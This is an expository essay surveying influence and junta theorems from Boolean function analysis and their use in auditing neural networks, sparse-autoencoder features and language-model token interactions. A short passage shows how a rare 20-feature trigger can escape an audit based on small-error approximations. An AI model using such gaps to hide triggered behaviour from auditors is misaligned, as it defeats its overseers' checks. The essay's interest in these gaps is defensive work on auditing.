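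To apply the inequality to the polynomial p, choose a threshold t near the average of p and let f be "yes" when p(x) > t. Dividing the weights at x by |p(x) - t| gives a certificate for f. This makes c(x) very large when p(x) is close to t, but the inequality averages 1/c(x), so these inputs contribute little. So some variable has influence on f at least of order Var(p)²/d⁴. When flipping this variable changes f, either p(x) is close to t or the flip changes p noticeably. For a typical threshold, p(x) is close to t on few inputs, so the variable must also have influence on p.

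The inequality comes from comparing each "yes" input x with each "no" input y. For each pair, τ is the sum, over the features on which x and y differ, of the feature's weight at x times its weight at y. Among these features, those with weight above τ at y have total weight less than 1 at x, so changing any of them leaves x a "yes". Blanc and colleagues then look for another "yes" input z that can be reached from y by flipping only the remaining features. Turning y into a "yes" requires flipping features with total weight at least 1, and each of these has weight at most τ, so z is at least 1/τ flips away. They prove that one can choose the inputs z so that the number of flips, averaged over all pairs of inputs (with other pairs counting as 0), is at most a quarter of the total influence. If the certificates have small total weight, τ is typically small, so the total influence must be large.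 A weighted version of this argument gives the bound for a single variable.

Choosing the inputs z is the hardest part. We can consider only the features on which x and y differ, and so assume that y is the opposite of x in every feature. We then need to send each "yes" input x to a "yes" input z as close as possible to the opposite of x. If any feature could be left unflipped, we could go through the features in order and flip each one if the result is still a "yes". But z must differ from x in all the features that were too expensive at y, and no procedure this simple is known for that case.

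The proof instead builds a matrix with a row and a column for each "yes" input. The entry for x and z is a product of symbols, one for each feature that has the same value in x and z. The determinant adds up, with plus and minus signs, the products from all the ways of assigning each x its own z. A term is minimal if no other term has an equal or lower exponent for every symbol. Setting the forbidden entries to 0 changes the determinant but not its minimal terms. In each minimal term, the number of times that a feature remains unflipped is within the limit set by its influence. Since these terms remain when the forbidden entries are 0, each comes from some permitted assignment.

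### Reading one feature after another

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes how to use influential variables to predict a function's output. We read the most influential variable, fix it at its value, and repeat with the function that remains until no variable has much influence. By the theorem, the remaining function is then nearly constant, so its average predicts the output well.

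The procedure can't go on for long. Total influence is at most d at the start. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, use the fact that each reading lowers the expected total influence of what remains by exactly the influence of the variable read. As long as the remaining variance is above a fixed limit, the theorem guarantees that this reduction isn't too small. Turturean calculates that, to predict a probability of degree d to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, it is enough to read

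(2d)^8 / (ε^14 · δ^8)

variables. For d = 2 and ε = δ = 10%, this is 6.6 × 10^26, so the formula is of theoretical interest only.

The short proof by Huffstutler and colleagues gives a better bound when the auditor needs only a yes-or-no answer. Suppose p is above ⅔ on the "yes" inputs and below ⅓ on the "no" inputs, and these together make up a fraction δ of all inputs. Then O(d^6/(εδ)²) readings are enough to give the right answer on all but a fraction ε of these inputs.

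The function with 20 context features shows how this differs from a list. The context features are far more influential than the content features, so the procedure reads those 20 first and then the one content feature they select. Those 21 values determine the output exactly. The selected content feature depends on the input, so over all inputs the procedure uses all 1,048,596 features. Pseudo-juntas also let the relevant features depend on the input, but their tests may have to read every feature to find the relevant ones.

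An auditor could use such a procedure to explain individual outputs, since the feature values the procedure has read nearly determine the output for most settings of the other features. But the bounds limit only the number of features read. Choosing the next feature requires knowing the influences in the function that remains, which for a network takes many evaluations at each step.

The theorem also holds when each feature is active with some other fixed probability p. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) shows that the versions for different p are equivalent, with losses that grow as a power of 1/p when p is small.

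### Features with a range of strengths

Now let the output be "yes" or "no" again, and let each feature be an independent number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Assuming a uniform distribution loses little generality, because a nondecreasing function of a uniform number can have any distribution, including that of a feature that is 0 on 99.9% of inputs and positive on the rest.

Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Yitzhak Katznelson and Linial extended the KKL theorem to this setting in 1992. They defined the influence of a feature as the probability, over random values of the other features, that the yes/no output still depends on this feature. With this definition, every balanced function again has a feature with influence at least of order (log n)/n.

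However, a large influence of this kind can mean very little. Suppose the output is "yes" when every one of a million features is at least one millionth, which happens on 37% of inputs. Each feature can determine the output whenever all the others are high enough, so each has influence 0.37, and the total influence is about 368,000. If we call a feature active when it falls below one millionth, the output is the negation of the OR of rare features from the previous section, whose total resampling influence is only 0.74. Under either definition, all the features have equal influence, and no short list of them predicts the output.

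The 1992 paper also claimed that, as with two-valued inputs, a small coalition could force either output. Friedgut reports finding that the paper's own example refutes this claim. Setting one feature to 0 forces a "no". But setting 100,000 of the million features to 1 raises the probability of "yes" only from 37% to 41%, because the other 900,000 must all still be high enough. Friedgut conjectured that a small coalition can always force at least one output.

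Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in 2026 with a coalition of order n/√(log n) for a fixed error. For a monotone function, they look for a feature whose lowest value reduces the probability of "yes" by at least a small multiple of √(log n)/n, fix the feature at that value, and repeat. They can do this at most O(n/√(log n)) times. If "yes" becomes rare, the fixed features are a coalition that forces "no". Otherwise the process stops because no remaining feature can lower the probability by much. They then represent each feature by many rare bits and apply Hatami's theorem on pseudo-juntas, which yields at most √n features that can force "yes".

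Friedgut's simplification, described earlier, reduces the coalition to order n/(ε log n) by giving each feature a small probability ρ of taking an extreme value and then applying the junta theorem. To return to the original distribution, the proof adds at most about 2ρn randomly chosen features to the listed ones and sets the added features to the favourable extreme. For large n, these added features make up most of the coalition.

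The simplification includes a junta theorem for continuous features. If f is monotone and its total influence in the 1992 sense is at most K, then a function of at most exp(O(K/ε)) features agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. To prove it, Friedgut writes each feature in binary and treats the digits as fair bits. With the other features fixed, the value of a monotone function depends only on whether the remaining feature exceeds a threshold. The feature's first digit may always matter, but its second matters only if its first matches the threshold's first digit, which happens half the time, and so on. The digits' influences therefore add up to at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the feature's influence. The total influence of all the digits is at most about 2K, so the original junta theorem applies to them.

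Without monotonicity, this theorem is false. Suppose we replace the 20 context features with a single number between 0 and 1 that selects one of a million content features, and the output is "yes" when the selected feature exceeds ½. The selecting feature has influence almost 1 and each content feature has influence one in a million, so the total is only about 2. Predicting the output with 10% error from a fixed list of features still requires a list containing 80% of the content features, even though reading two features is enough on any one input.

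## What do the theorems assume about how inputs are distributed?

Every theorem so far assumes that the features are independent, or nearly so, whether they are fair bits, rarely active or real numbers. Features in a real network depend on one another because they respond to the same text. A passage about Christmas tends to activate features for December, gifts and churches together. Friedgut's theorem can fail completely when features are dependent, even if every pair is almost uncorrelated.

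### A hidden common cause

Let b be a fair bit that is not one of the features. Given b, each of the n = 1,000,000 features independently equals b with probability ½ + n^(-1/4), or about 0.532. The output f is the majority vote of the features.

If b = 1, the features add up to about 63,200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. A single flip can change the outcome only at or next to a tie, which is 63 standard deviations away, so the total influence is below 10^-860. Yet f is balanced, because it almost always equals b.

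This function needs many features, although its total influence is so low that by the standards of Friedgut's theorem it should need almost none. One feature alone matches the output only 53.2% of the time. No rule on k features does better than their majority, which matches the output with probability about Φ(2√k/n^(1/4)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Reaching 99% accuracy takes about 1.35√n features, which is 1,350 here and would be 1.35 million if n were a trillion. Because this number grows with n, no bound that depends only on total influence and error can hold.

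Even the Poincaré inequality fails here, because the variance is 1 but inputs where one flip changes the output practically never occur. Nearly all the probability lies in two distant clusters, and a typical "yes" input is about 31,600 flips from a tie.

The list is long because each feature agrees only weakly with b. If each feature agreed with b 90% of the time, any five of them would predict the output with 99.1% accuracy. Each feature's influence would still be practically 0, so Friedgut's method, which lists the features whose influence is above a threshold, would return an empty list even though a good short one exists.

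The direct test of a list still works for any input distribution if we redraw the unlisted features from their joint distribution given the listed ones. The rate at which the output changes is still between one and two times the error of the best rule that uses only the listed features. For a list of 1,350 features, that rate is between 1% and 2%. If an auditor instead redrew the unlisted features as independent coin flips, the output would change about 47% of the time, and the auditor would wrongly reject the list.

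### Setting a feature and observing it

Setting a tenth of the variables in the tribes function can almost guarantee a "no", but reading those variables reveals very little about the output. With the hidden bit, by contrast, reading 1,350 features is enough to predict the output almost with certainty, even though changing it requires controlling about 60,000.

Physicists know a natural version of the same example. The Ising model, originally a model of magnets, gives each setting x of n variables with values ±1 a probability proportional to

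exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij x_i x_j),

where a positive J_ij makes variables i and j tend to agree. Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences in Mixing Measures*, consider variables on a grid of side L in d dimensions, each interacting with its neighbours. If the interactions are strong (physicists speak of low temperature), most variables lean the same way. Each variable's influence on a majority vote is then exponentially small in L^(d-1), and setting any vanishing fraction of the variables hardly affects the outcome. But if we merely observe that a modest number of randomly chosen variables are all 1, the majority is almost certainly 1 too.

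For some distributions, a variable's correlation with the output can be used in place of its influence. Koehler and colleagues recount that Graham and Grimmett proved a version of KKL for monotone functions of variables that tend to rise together, however strong the dependence. In this version, some variable has a covariance with the output of at least order (log n)/n. In the hidden-bit example, every feature has a covariance of 0.063 with the output, so we could detect a connection from ordinary data that we could never detect by flipping features. But we could not tell from the data whether a feature helps to produce the output or only varies with it.

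### Weakly dependent features

The KKL theorem itself extends to dependent variables if the dependence is weak enough. Koehler and colleagues replace the noise in the proof by a process that repeatedly picks a variable and redraws it given all the others. They make three assumptions:

- whatever values the other variables have, each value of a variable keeps a probability bounded away from 0;
- each variable interacts directly with at most Δ others;
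- the redrawing process satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which is equivalent to hypercontractivity.

Some variable then has influence at least c · Var(f) · (log n)/n, where c depends on the constants in these assumptions but not on n. For monotone functions, the theorem also gives a coalition of order n/log n variables that can nearly always force the output "yes".

For independent bits, applying noise before or after taking a derivative gives the same result up to a constant factor. When the variables are dependent, the order matters, because redrawing one variable affects its neighbours, which in turn affect theirs. Koehler and colleagues write the difference as a sum over chains of neighbouring variables. They run the noise process only for a time of order 1/Δ², which is too short for long chains to contribute much.

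*Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature* (Chen, Chen and Zhang, 2026) removed the limit on the number of neighbours. Let R_ij be the most that flipping variable j can change the probability that variable i is 1, with all other variables fixed. The paper requires bounded probabilities, bounded column sums of the matrix R, and a spectral norm of R that is below 1 by a fixed margin. The conditions on R hold, for example, if each feature affects at most ten others and is affected by at most ten, with each effect no larger than 0.09. The proof weights each flip according to how probable the flipped input is, then shows that noise can't make the vector of weighted derivatives much longer than its average length before the noise.

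The theorem holds for an Ising model if the absolute values of each variable's interactions add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin. We can't raise this limit in general. Suppose a million features all interact equally and each feature's interactions add up to 1.1. Each feature then agrees with the majority about 75% of the time and near-ties practically never occur, so the influences on a majority vote vanish as before.

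These theorems concern influential variables, and a junta theorem would also have to bound the combined effect of all the weak ones. Part of Friedgut's argument has a counterpart for dependent inputs. Suppose we erase each variable with probability δ and redraw all the erased ones together, given the rest, and the output changes with probability at most ε. In *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*, Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues (2026) show that a polynomial of degree of order log(1/ε)/δ then approximates the function, under conditions that cover most Ising models known to be weakly dependent. This corresponds to the step in Friedgut's proof that drops the high-order terms. It also means that learning a linear classifier from examples takes about as long as with independent features, roughly n^(1/ε²) steps up to constants and logarithms in the exponent.

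Junta theorems do exist for one simple kind of dependence between variables. A slice consists of all inputs with exactly k active variables, each input equally likely, and changing an input means swapping an active variable for an inactive one. Wimmer proved Friedgut's theorem for slices, and Filmus (2014), in *Orthogonal basis for functions over a slice of the Boolean hypercube*, simplified the proof by constructing polynomials that play the role of parities. Bouyrie (2017), in *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models*, also covers real-valued functions. A slice is a crude model of a sparse autoencoder that activates a fixed number of features on each input. But if only 50 features out of a million are active, the features behave much like independent rare ones. The chance that at least one of 20,000 particular features is active is then 64%, and no short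 list of features predicts whether one is.

Permutations have the same problem. When 1,000 numbered cards are shuffled, at least one card lands in the position that matches its number 63% of the time. Swapping two random cards changes whether there is a match only about 0.15% of the time, yet reading 20 positions hardly improves on always guessing that there is one. According to *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, the theorem about decision lists carries over to permutations, with rules that specify which cards may be in certain positions. In this example, one rule per card is enough, such as "card 7 is in position 7".

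*Toward a KKL Theorem for any HDX* (Hopkins, 2026) allows some combinations of features to be impossible. Suppose each input activates exactly three features, every feature is compatible with at least five sixths of all the features, and all triples of mutually compatible features are equally likely. Take an input with the behaviour, remove one of its three features at random, and draw a compatible replacement. If this ends the behaviour with probability at most ⅓ - δ, then for some feature, at least a fraction δ/2 of the inputs containing it have the behaviour. For a rare behaviour, such a feature is a booster like those in Bourgain's theorem for rare features, but it need not be part of a short list that predicts the output.

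### Would learned features qualify?

The Poincaré inequality provides a simple check, because it can hold with constant C only if no eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix exceeds C. In the form that suits dependent variables, the inequality bounds a function's variance by C times the sum, over all variables, of the average variance that remains when we redraw only that variable. To derive the check, we rescale every feature to have variance 1 and apply the inequality to a weighted sum of features whose squared weights add up to 1. The bound is then at most C, and the largest variance such a sum can have is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix.

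In the hidden-bit example, the largest eigenvalue is about 4,000, even though any two features have a correlation of only 0.004 and an auditor who tested pairs would probably call them independent. The KKL theorem improves on simple averaging by a factor of order log n, which is about 14 for a million features. Losing a factor of 4,000 in the constant would more than cancel that improvement.

Real text seems to have hidden causes of this sort. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) removed very common function words from a collection of Wikipedia articles and used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as stand-ins for features. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The covariance matrix was approximately low-rank, meaning that a few shared patterns account for much of the variation.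 For instance, the names of months are correlated in a cycle, and "Christmas" tends to appear with "December". If 100 such patterns accounted for half the variance of a million features, their eigenvalues would average 5,000.

The requirement of bounded probabilities looks no easier to meet. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how often the features in each of a million pairs occurred in the same document, across a sample of 5,000 texts. More pairs scored high on conditional occurrence, where one feature nearly implies the other, than on a symmetric measure of co-occurrence. Some pairs fired on the same word or on consecutive words, sometimes because both features tracked the same concept. If one feature nearly always accompanies another, its probability of being inactive given that the other is active is close to 0, and the constants in the theorems become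 very poor.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fitted an Ising model to data on which features were active together, to find groups of strongly correlated or anti-correlated features. An auditor could use such a fit to check Chen and colleagues' condition by testing whether the absolute values of each feature's interactions add up to less than 1. This is unlikely to hold for every feature when some of them form strongly linked groups.

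The groups also matter for steering a model. Bhalla and colleagues found that a language model represents concepts such as days of the week and temperature along curves, and that several features may each cover a different stretch of one curve. Changing one of these features alone pushes the activation off the curve, to a state the network may never produce, and they suggest that this is why steering through single features often works poorly. When they instead moved gradually from the average activation for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

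Flipping can therefore overstate influence as well as understate it. Suppose two features are always equal, and the output is "yes" exactly when they differ. The output is "no" on every input that occurs, but flipping either feature changes it to "yes", so the total influence is 2. Redrawing each feature from its distribution given the other would yield the correct total, 0.

Learned features as a whole probably don't meet the conditions of these theorems. They might come closer within a narrow context, where the main hidden causes are fixed. Adding the causes to the list can also help. A dictionary feature for b, for example, would predict the majority vote almost perfectly on its own. Its influence would still be 0, because the vote doesn't use it, so the auditor would have to find it by a method other than measuring influence.

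### What a small error can hide

The input distribution also determines what counts as a small error. Suppose again that the features are independent fair bits, and that a behaviour occurs only when 20 particular features are all active. Each of them is pivotal on one input in 2^19, so the total influence is about 0.00004. A function that always answers "no" is wrong on one input in 1,048,576. At any ordinary error level, an empty list of features therefore satisfies Friedgut's theorem, even though it omits the trigger that a safety check would look for.

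The error can be much larger under another distribution. If each of the 20 features were active 90% of the time, the behaviour would occur on 12% of inputs. Someone who knows the trigger can also cause the behaviour deliberately, however rare it is in the auditor's sample.

Requiring a smaller error makes the theorem's bound too large to be useful. To miss at most a tenth of the behaviour's occurrences, ε would have to be a tenth of the behaviour's probability, which makes I/ε equal to 400. Even the best version of the bound in the earlier table grows like 3^(I/ε), which is about 10^190 here, although the correct list has 20 features.

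### The least influence a rare behaviour can have

For rare behaviours, the useful comparison is between the total influence and the smallest value it could have. For a behaviour of probability μ, we already have a lower bound, which mathematicians call the edge-isoperimetric inequality:

I(f) ≥ 2μ · log₂(1/μ).

A short proof uses entropy. Let X be a random input on which the behaviour occurs. It is uniform over μ · 2^n inputs, so its entropy is n - log₂(1/μ) bits. Now suppose we know every feature of X except feature i. If i is pivotal, the missing value can only be the one that produces the behaviour. Otherwise both values are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. On average, the remaining uncertainty about feature i is therefore the probability that i is not pivotal. The entropy of X is at least the sum of these n quantities, because revealing the features one by one leaves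 each with at least as much uncertainty as it has when we know all the others. Hence

n - log₂(1/μ) ≥ n - (average number of pivotal features at X).

So if a behaviour occurs on one input in a million, those inputs have on average at least 20 features that would each stop it if flipped alone. Each edge of the cube where the output changes has exactly one end where the behaviour occurs, so the total influence is 2μ times this average, which gives the inequality. Equality holds exactly when the behaviour is an AND of features or their negations, as in the example with 20 features.

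### Error relative to the behaviour's probability

If we write the total influence as 2μ(log₂(1/μ) + M), then M is the average number of pivotal features, beyond the minimum of log₂(1/μ), at inputs with the behaviour. For example, if a behaviour has eight separate triggers of 20 features each, about 20 features are pivotal when it occurs and log₂(1/μ) is about 17, so M is about 3. In general, M is about log₂ S for a small number S of separate triggers of equal size.

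If M is far below 1, a single AND approximates the function well. Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2018), in *On the Structure of Subsets of the Discrete Cube*, proved that a function whose total influence is close to the minimum is close to a function that attains it. When μ is a power of ½, some AND differs from the function on at most a fraction C · M · μ of inputs, where C is a constant they conjecture to be 2. For other values of μ, the function with the least influence has a nested form, such as "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" for μ = ⅜.

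For larger M, we can use Keller and Lifshitz's theorem, which approximates the function by an OR of 2^(2^(O(M/ε))) ANDs, each of at most log₂(1/μ) + 2^(O(M/ε)) features. The error is at most εμ, so the approximation can't treat a rare behaviour as one that never happens.

The proof splits the function on its most influential feature and approximates the two halves separately. If the behaviour is very rare in one half, "never" is a good enough approximation there and needs no rules. Otherwise the proof combines the rules for both halves, and this doubling can happen only a bounded number of times. The proof also needs some feature to have substantial influence. For common behaviours, the KKL theorem guarantees this. For rare ones, Keller and Lifshitz rearrange the "yes" inputs so that all have x₁ = 1, without raising the total influence or the influence of any other feature. Within that half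 of the cube, the behaviour is twice as common, with the same bound on M. They repeat this until KKL applies, and conclude that some feature has influence at least 2^(-O(M)) · μ when μ is at most ½.

An example shows why the number of ANDs has to be doubly exponential in M. Suppose a behaviour requires 20 switches to be active and also at least one active feature in each of 1,024 blocks of ten. Then M is only about 8.6, but the number of ANDs in any OR of ANDs with a relative error of 10% is exponential in a multiple of 1,024. Keller and Lifshitz used examples of this kind to refute Kahn and Kalai's conjecture that ANDs of order log(1/μ) features are enough whenever the influence is within a constant factor of the minimum. The behaviour in the example is easy to describe, so needing many ANDs doesn't always mean that a behaviour is complicated.

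An approximation with a small relative error can still omit a trigger that is rare compared with the others. If a behaviour occurs when ten particular features are all active, or when 20 others are all active, the second trigger accounts for only 0.1% of occurrences, so an approximation with a relative error of 1% may omit it.

An auditor would also need an example of the behaviour to estimate M. Finding one by random sampling takes about a million inputs on average for the trigger with 20 features, and would take about 1.1 trillion for a trigger with 40. Once the auditor has an example for the 20-feature trigger, flipping each of the million features one at a time in that input reveals all 20.

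## Do trained networks have low total influence?

Whether the junta theorems can help with a particular network depends on the total influence of the behaviour being studied, which we have to measure. For a yes-or-no behaviour of n features, total influence is n times the probability that flipping a random feature of a random input changes the output. If a behaviour of a million features has total influence 5, one flip in 200,000 changes the output on average. In 20 million flips we would expect about 100 changes, give or take 10, so the estimate of total influence would be accurate to about 10%. Each flip takes two evaluations, so a network that runs 1,000 times a second would need about 11 hours.

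An auditor could save evaluations by flipping many variables at the same input, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the pivotal variables are concentrated on a few inputs. The earlier function with total influence 978 equals x₁ unless ten other features are all active. An auditor who flipped every feature at each of 100 random inputs would have a 91% chance of never seeing an input with all ten active, and would then estimate a total influence of about 1.

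Finding out that total influence is high can be much cheaper. A set S contributes at most δ|S| f̂(S)² to the noise sensitivity NS_δ(f), the probability that the output changes when we flip each variable with probability δ, so

I(f) ≥ NS_δ(f)/δ.

Suppose the total influence is 5 and all the weight is on sets of five variables. With δ = 1%, the output changes 4.8% of the time, so 1,000 pairs of evaluations give about 48 changes and a lower bound on the total influence of about 4.8. For a million features and 10% error, Friedgut's theorem gives an informative bound only when the total influence is below about 1.4, so this estimate is enough to show that the theorem won't help. The method can't show that total influence is low, because the lower bound can be far below the true value. A majority vote of a million features has a noise sensitivity of 6.4% at δ = 1%, which gives a lower bound of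 6.4, but its total influence is 798.

### Which variables, and what counts as a change?

Networks don't come with a list of two-valued variables, so anyone measuring total influence has to choose the variables. Suppose a network takes a number from 0 to 127 as input and outputs whether its binary form contains an odd number of ones. If the number is a single token, resampling it changes the output half the time, so the total resampling influence is ½. If the number is given as seven bits, resampling any one bit changes the output half the time, so the total is 3.5.

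A word's influence also depends on which replacements we allow. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's output from positive to negative. Replacing it with "always" should do the same, but replacing it with "rarely" should not.

The input distribution can change the answer even more. A majority vote of 100 fair bits has total influence 8. If each bit is 1 with probability 70%, near-ties become so rare that the average number of pivotal bits falls to 0.002.

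For real-valued outputs, such as probabilities, total influence also depends on whether one sums the sizes of the changes or their squares. An example from Biau is the average of s features with values 0 and 1. Flipping one feature changes the average by 1/s, so the sizes sum to 1 and the squares sum to 1/s.

### Transformers that read bits

The cleanest experiments run transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on strings of random bits, so the variables are independent fair coin flips, as the classical theorems assume.

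Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) summarise the earlier work in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. This helped the transformers generalise even when some training labels were wrong. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that transformers struggle to learn highly sensitive functions such as parity, even though there are weights that would let them compute these functions. In the same year, Vasudeva and colleagues used average sensitivity to track grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise after a long period without progress.

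*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) explains part of this bias. It considers a fixed-size transformer that reads increasingly long strings and must give each answer with a fixed margin of confidence. A transformer combines information across positions by taking weighted averages, so one bit in a string of N typically shifts an average by an amount of order 1/N. Normalisation steps, which rescale the network's activity, can magnify this shift, but the paper proves that strong magnification at a given string requires weights from a small part of the space of possible weights. For long strings, a transformer with random weights therefore almost surely has some inputs at which no bit is pivotal.

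Every input to parity has a pivotal bit, so almost no choice of weights computes parity for all long strings. The same is true of the function x₁, where the first bit is always pivotal. Majority has many inputs without a pivotal bit, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a substantial set of weights computes it.

An auditor hoping for juntas would want the opposite of this theorem, which excludes a function that depends on one variable and has total influence 1, but allows one that depends on every variable and has total influence of order √N. The theorem also doesn't limit total influence. For a transformer with four layers of width 128, it guarantees about N^10.9 inputs without pivotal bits once N is large enough. If N = 1,000 is large enough, that is about 4 × 10^32 of the 10^301 inputs, and the rest could have any number of pivotal bits.

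Kövér and colleagues first measured the average sensitivity of transformers with random weights on strings of 100 bits. They tested 500 networks for each of four ways of choosing the weights, and most had an average sensitivity close to 0. By the Poincaré inequality, such networks are nearly constant, so we can learn little from their low sensitivity about behaviours that occur on a sizeable share of inputs.

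With 10,000 training strings, every network trained on x₁ or on majority learned it perfectly, so the theorem's obstacle to learning x₁ doesn't show up for 100-bit strings. The networks trained on parity failed to learn it. They became more sensitive at some inputs, but never came close to having all 100 bits pivotal at every input.

The success with majority is a problem for listing relevant features, because no short list of bits predicts a majority. On 100 bits, majority has no pivotal bit on 84% of inputs and about 50 pivotal bits on the rest, so its total influence is about 8. This is low compared with 100, and it is the kind of result people mean when they say that transformers prefer insensitive functions, but it is above ln 100 = 4.6. A preference for low sensitivity can therefore rule out parity and still leave functions that are far from any junta.

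Transformers also learn some functions that behave like parity. Haris and colleagues trained them on the parity of two or three hidden bits in strings of up to 100, with some labels flipped at random, and on adding two numbers modulo 113. In both tasks, changing any relevant input always changes the correct answer. The networks learned both, though only after long periods without progress. These functions are juntas on two or three variables, so they are consistent with a short list of relevant features. But they show that trained networks can use features that are useless individually, such as two features that produce a behaviour only when exactly one of them is active.

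The architecture also doesn't fix a network's total influence. Haris and colleagues found that networks become more sensitive to noise as they learn a parity, as they must to compute it. A transformer also became more sensitive as it learned to predict the next token of Wikipedia text. They then rewarded networks during training for giving the same output after random changes to the input. With this reward, the network trained on text remained stable and reached high accuracy in about 75% fewer training steps. On modular addition, training took about 3,300 steps instead of about 4,500. A developer could therefore try to train a network to have low total influence, perhaps without slowing training.

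### Building a network from influential variables

Another approach is to choose the influential variables first and build the network from them. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) does this with a procedure called MACCHIATO. The procedure starts by predicting 0 for every input and marks the training examples where this is wrong. It estimates each variable's influence on this pattern of errors and selects a few variables with the highest estimates. ESPRESSO, a standard program for simplifying logical formulas, then finds a short formula in those variables that predicts the errors. MACCHIATO flips its prediction wherever the formula indicates an error, then repeats the process with the errors that remain. Each step uses only a few variables, but different steps can use different ones.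 Finally, the procedure translates the formulas exactly into a small neural network.

On artificial tasks whose answers depend on a few hidden variables, these networks did better than ordinarily trained networks of the same depth and width in several settings, particularly with little data, but worse in others. So ordinary training doesn't always exploit a short list of relevant variables well, even when one exists.

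MACCHIATO has only a fixed set of examples, so it needs pairs that differ in exactly one variable to estimate influences. Among 10,000 random inputs of 20 bits, there are about 950 such pairs, or 48 for each variable. With 40 bits, the expected number of pairs is 0.002. Ghoukasian and Kratsios therefore prove their guarantee for influence estimates under the assumption that one can observe flipped inputs directly. Someone auditing a trained network can do that, because the network produces an output for any input the auditor constructs.

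### Words as variables

For language models, the variables are most commonly the words or tokens of the input. Haris and colleagues measured the influence of each token on the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa, with inputs of 256 tokens. They used gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a token's numerical representation shifts slightly, rather than replacing tokens. They found that only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence.

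Haris and colleagues contrast this with the 1,024 such tokens that they say Friedgut's theorem would allow, and conclude that the theorem is too loose to describe language models. The comparison doesn't test the theorem, because in any function at most ten variables can each have a tenth of the total. Influence is still concentrated, since five such tokens together have at least half of the total, whereas any five tokens in a majority vote of 256 would have about 2%. But the first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, so part of the concentration reflects position rather than meaning. All the other tokens had some influence too.

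They also bounded the weight on sets of about 15 or more tokens, relative to the average squared output. The bounds from total influence were 0.3% for GPT-2, 4.3% for Gemma and 19% for RoBERTa. If these are the usual bounds, total influence divided by 15, the total influences were about 0.05, 0.6 and 2.9. These are low, but by the Poincaré inequality, GPT-2's would mean that its output hardly varied over the inputs tested.

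Bounds from noise stability were tighter, at 2% or less for every model. For a yes-or-no function, a tail of 2% at level 15 would meet the condition of Bourgain's theorem with ε of about 0.08. But the theorem's bound on the list's length grows exponentially with the level, and 2^15 is 32,768, far more than the 256 tokens. These models also have real-valued outputs, for which the known theorems need a vastly smaller tail.

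Kang and colleagues looked for the interactions themselves. A prompt of n words has 2^n versions, depending on which words are masked. The model's output on these versions, such as its score for positive sentiment, is a real-valued function of n two-valued variables, and SPEX estimates the function's largest Fourier coefficients. It evaluates the model on a structured family of masks and uses the outputs to calculate the sums of coefficients over large groups of sets. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them. SPEX then changes all the masks by the same pattern, which reverses the sign of a coefficient if the pattern changes an odd number of the words in its set. After several such patterns, a decoding method from telecommunications can identify the words in the set from the signs. For a prompt of 1,000 to 2,000 words, SPEX needs about 43,000 evaluations.

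The table gives averages for some of the prompts. A version of DistilBERT classified sentiment, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. The last two columns show how much of the variance over random masks is explained by all the terms SPEX found, and by a sum of separate effects of single words or sentences.

| Task | Variables per prompt | Terms found | Variance explained by these terms | By single variables |
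|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 100% | 84% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 82% | 63% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 256–511 words | 100 | 76% | 62% |
| Questions about a paragraph | 32–63 words | 77 | 58% | 29% |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 55% | 48% |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 87% | 38% |
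| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 63% | 53% |

The percentages for longer reviews resemble those of a majority vote, which has 64% of its weight on single voters and about 80% on sets of up to five. The reviews differ in how few terms account for most of the variance. In the longest reviews in the table, 100 terms explain about three quarters of it, whereas the largest 100 terms in a majority vote of 300 words would carry only about a fifth of the weight. This is the best evidence so far that a language model's output can depend mainly on a short list of word combinations.

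The SPEX result doesn't show that total influence is low, because it leaves some of the variance unexplained. Kang and colleagues set up SPEX to find sets of up to about five words, since larger ones seemed to be rare. For the reviews of 256 to 511 words, the terms it found explain 76% of the variance, so they contribute at most about 5 × 0.76 = 3.8 times the variance to the total influence. The other 24% may come from many weak low-order terms, which would add little and leave total influence below log n. If it came from sets of 100 words, it would add 24 times the variance and put total influence far above log n. SPEX can't distinguish these cases.

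Some interactions involve several words. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which together pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words are typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been answering that puzzle instead.

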